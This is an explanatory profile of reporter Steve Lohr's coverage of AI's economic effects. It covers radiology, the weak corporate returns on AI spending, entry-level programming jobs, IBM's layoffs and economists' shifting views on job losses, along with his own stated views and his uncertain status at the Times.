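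Working with AI also creates problems for radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that people would not. The radiologist then has to find a few errors among many correct answers. Nina Kottler, a medical AI executive, asked in Knowable Magazine how to ensure that radiologists accept the AI's judgment when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. She thinks there are ways to do this, but not easy ones. Lohr had earlier wanted a "human in the loop" for lending decisions, where the same difficulty would arise.

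Radiology is a useful case but hard to generalize from. American regulators have to approve a tool separately for each diagnosis, which takes many months and can cost more than $1 million. Doctors are also legally responsible for what they miss, and demand for scans is high. Customer service agents and junior programmers have much less protection.

### Returns on AI spending

In August 2025, Lohr reported in *Companies are pouring billions into AI. It has yet to pay off* that most companies couldn't yet see gains in worker efficiency from AI in their results. He compared this to the "productivity paradox" of the personal computer boom, when businesses spent heavily on computers with little evidence that workers had become more efficient. The consulting firm McKinsey had found that nearly eight in ten companies used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and that just as many reported "no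 significant bottom-line impact". S&P Global, a data firm, surveyed more than 1,000 managers and found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI pilot projects had risen from 17 to 42 percent in a year.

At JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, about 200,000 employees had access to an AI assistant. Roughly half used it regularly, and by their own estimates they spent up to four hours less a week on basic office tasks. But a saved hour raises profits only if the worker does something useful with it or the bank manages with fewer people. The gain was clearer among the bank's wealth advisers, who could make recommendations nearly twice as fast with a specialized assistant, which increased sales. Lori Beer, the bank's technology chief, told Lohr that it had also shut down probably hundreds of AI projects, though many left behind ideas and code that other projects used.

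USAA, which sells insurance and banking services to military families, had given an AI assistant to its 16,000 customer service workers. The workers liked it, but the company had not yet calculated whether it paid off. Its call centers still took about 200,000 calls a day, and an executive said these customers "want a human voice".

Lohr wrote that it could be years before AI paid off across the economy. Fortune (2026) reported in February that economists disagreed about this. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argued that the gains were finally visible. New official figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output grows while employers add few workers, each worker must be producing more, but AI is only one possible reason. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation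 statistics.

Later evidence from 2026 mostly fits Lohr's article. Ma (2026) noted in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that some of those executives were cutting jobs anyway. In October, Slok wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Slok had already expressed skepticism eight months earlier, so this adds less than a new source would. The comparison with computers is also a reason not to conclude too much from weak early results, since American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s.

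### Beginners and the threat to jobs

Lohr's article "How Do You Teach Computer Science in the A.I. Era?" was about computer science students, who had more to fear from AI than radiologists did. It was published on June 30, 2025, according to Bucknell University's *How Do You Teach Computer Science in the A.I. Era?* A college senior told Lohr that a computer science degree used to be "a golden ticket". According to the extract in Slashdot's *How Do You Teach Computer Science in the Age of AI?*, companies' demand for workers with two years of experience or less had fallen 65 percent in three years. Technology companies were using AI for some coding, eliminating some entry-level work. AI was probably not the only cause of the fall, because interest rates had also risen and the industry had hired heavily during the pandemic.

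Universities were trying to work out what to teach instead. Learning Ecosystems, an education blog, quotes the article's prediction that courses will focus less on coding and more on "computational thinking", or breaking a problem into smaller tasks and solving it step by step. Students would also learn how AI works, how to use it responsibly and when to doubt it. A Bucknell professor who responded to the article could not imagine a program staying relevant without "a massive overhaul". Lohr had described in *Go To* how easier languages brought more people into programming. AI was making programming easier still, but beginners were now finding it harder to get hired.

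In November 2025, Lohr reported in *IBM to cut thousands of workers amid AI boom* (2025) that IBM planned to lay off thousands of people, a "low single-digit percentage" of its workforce. IBM attributed the cuts to a shift toward faster-growing businesses in AI consulting and software. It has regularly laid off some workers while hiring others, a process it calls "work force rebalancing". So these people were losing their jobs because IBM wanted to sell different things, not because AI was doing their work.

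Economists grew more worried about AI's effect on jobs in 2026. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a Times article reprinted without a byline, reported in April that most economists still saw little evidence of disruption but thought it could come soon. Researchers at Stanford had found falling employment among entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution said she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research. In a survey, most economists expected only slightly faster growth, but they foresaw the loss of millions of jobs if AI improved rapidly, which they considered unlikely but plausible. AI has advanced quickly since that survey, so the rapid-improvement scenario deserves more weight now than they gave it.

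The public is also worried. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Klein cites a March 2026 poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

The case against mass job losses rests largely on what Lohr observed at Mayo, that a job consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them reliably. The Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI would "reshape" more than half of American jobs within two to three years but replace far fewer. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI will also create new tasks, many of them unproductive overhead. Adoption also takes time, and Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. In April, nearly one in five companies told the Census Bureau they had used AI in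 the previous two weeks. That is far below McKinsey's eight in ten, probably because the bureau counts small businesses and asks only about recent use.

In The Star's *AI doesn't have to mean layoffs* (2026), another Times reprint, Brynjolfsson said many people wrongly believe that cutting labor costs is the only way to get productivity from AI. The article's main example is a factory in Le Vaudreuil, France, owned by the electrical equipment company Schneider, where workers used AI to help develop a new contactor, a kind of electrical switch, that plugs in without wiring. The end of the article, in The New York Times (2026), describes a drawback. The plant's manager said of the new switch, "Now a robot can install it," whereas installing the old one took an electrician.

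AI augmented the workers at Schneider and helped to automate part of an electrician's job somewhere else. A reporter who visits only the factory would see the first effect and could miss the second. A visit to one hospital has the same limit, so Lohr's finding at Mayo can be correct without settling how AI affects employment overall. Economists in the April article say that depends on how fast the change comes and how many industries it affects at once. Slow change gives older workers time to retire and younger ones time to retrain, but if the change is fast and broad, displaced workers will have few other jobs to move to.

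### His own views on AI

In these articles Lohr mostly leaves the forecasts to other people. He has been a little more open on The Small Business Advocate, Jim Blasingame's radio program for business owners, which has summaries of several undated interviews with him. In one, Lohr expected AI to become a bigger part of everyone's future, with more of it designed for small companies and their budgets. In another, he discussed how technology had disrupted some small businesses but had "on balance" been good for them. The summaries are in the program's words, so they are only a rough guide to his opinions.

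In January 2022, Lohr discussed research that attributed widening economic disparity partly to AI on WNYC, a New York public radio station. Autor had instead blamed institutions when he spoke to Lohr in 2020. Lohr was presenting other people's research both times, so neither case shows which explanation he believes.

According to Prowly, he also reported in the autumn of 2025 on a United Nations meeting that announced a "global dialogue" on AI governance and an international panel on the technology's risks and rewards. A search found no statement of his own on AI safety or catastrophic risk, and none on regulating AI since his remarks about lending algorithms in 2015 and 2016.

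### His position at the Times

The last confirmation that Lohr was reporting for the Times is his November 2025 article on the IBM layoffs. At the end of the radiologist article that May, the paper described him as writing about "technology and its impact on the economy, jobs and the workplace." Prowly lists him as a technology and economics reporter, but its entry is undated, and press contact databases can keep a job title long after someone has left. Searches found no article under his name from 2026 and no announcement that he had left or retired, so it is unclear whether he still worked there in December 2026.
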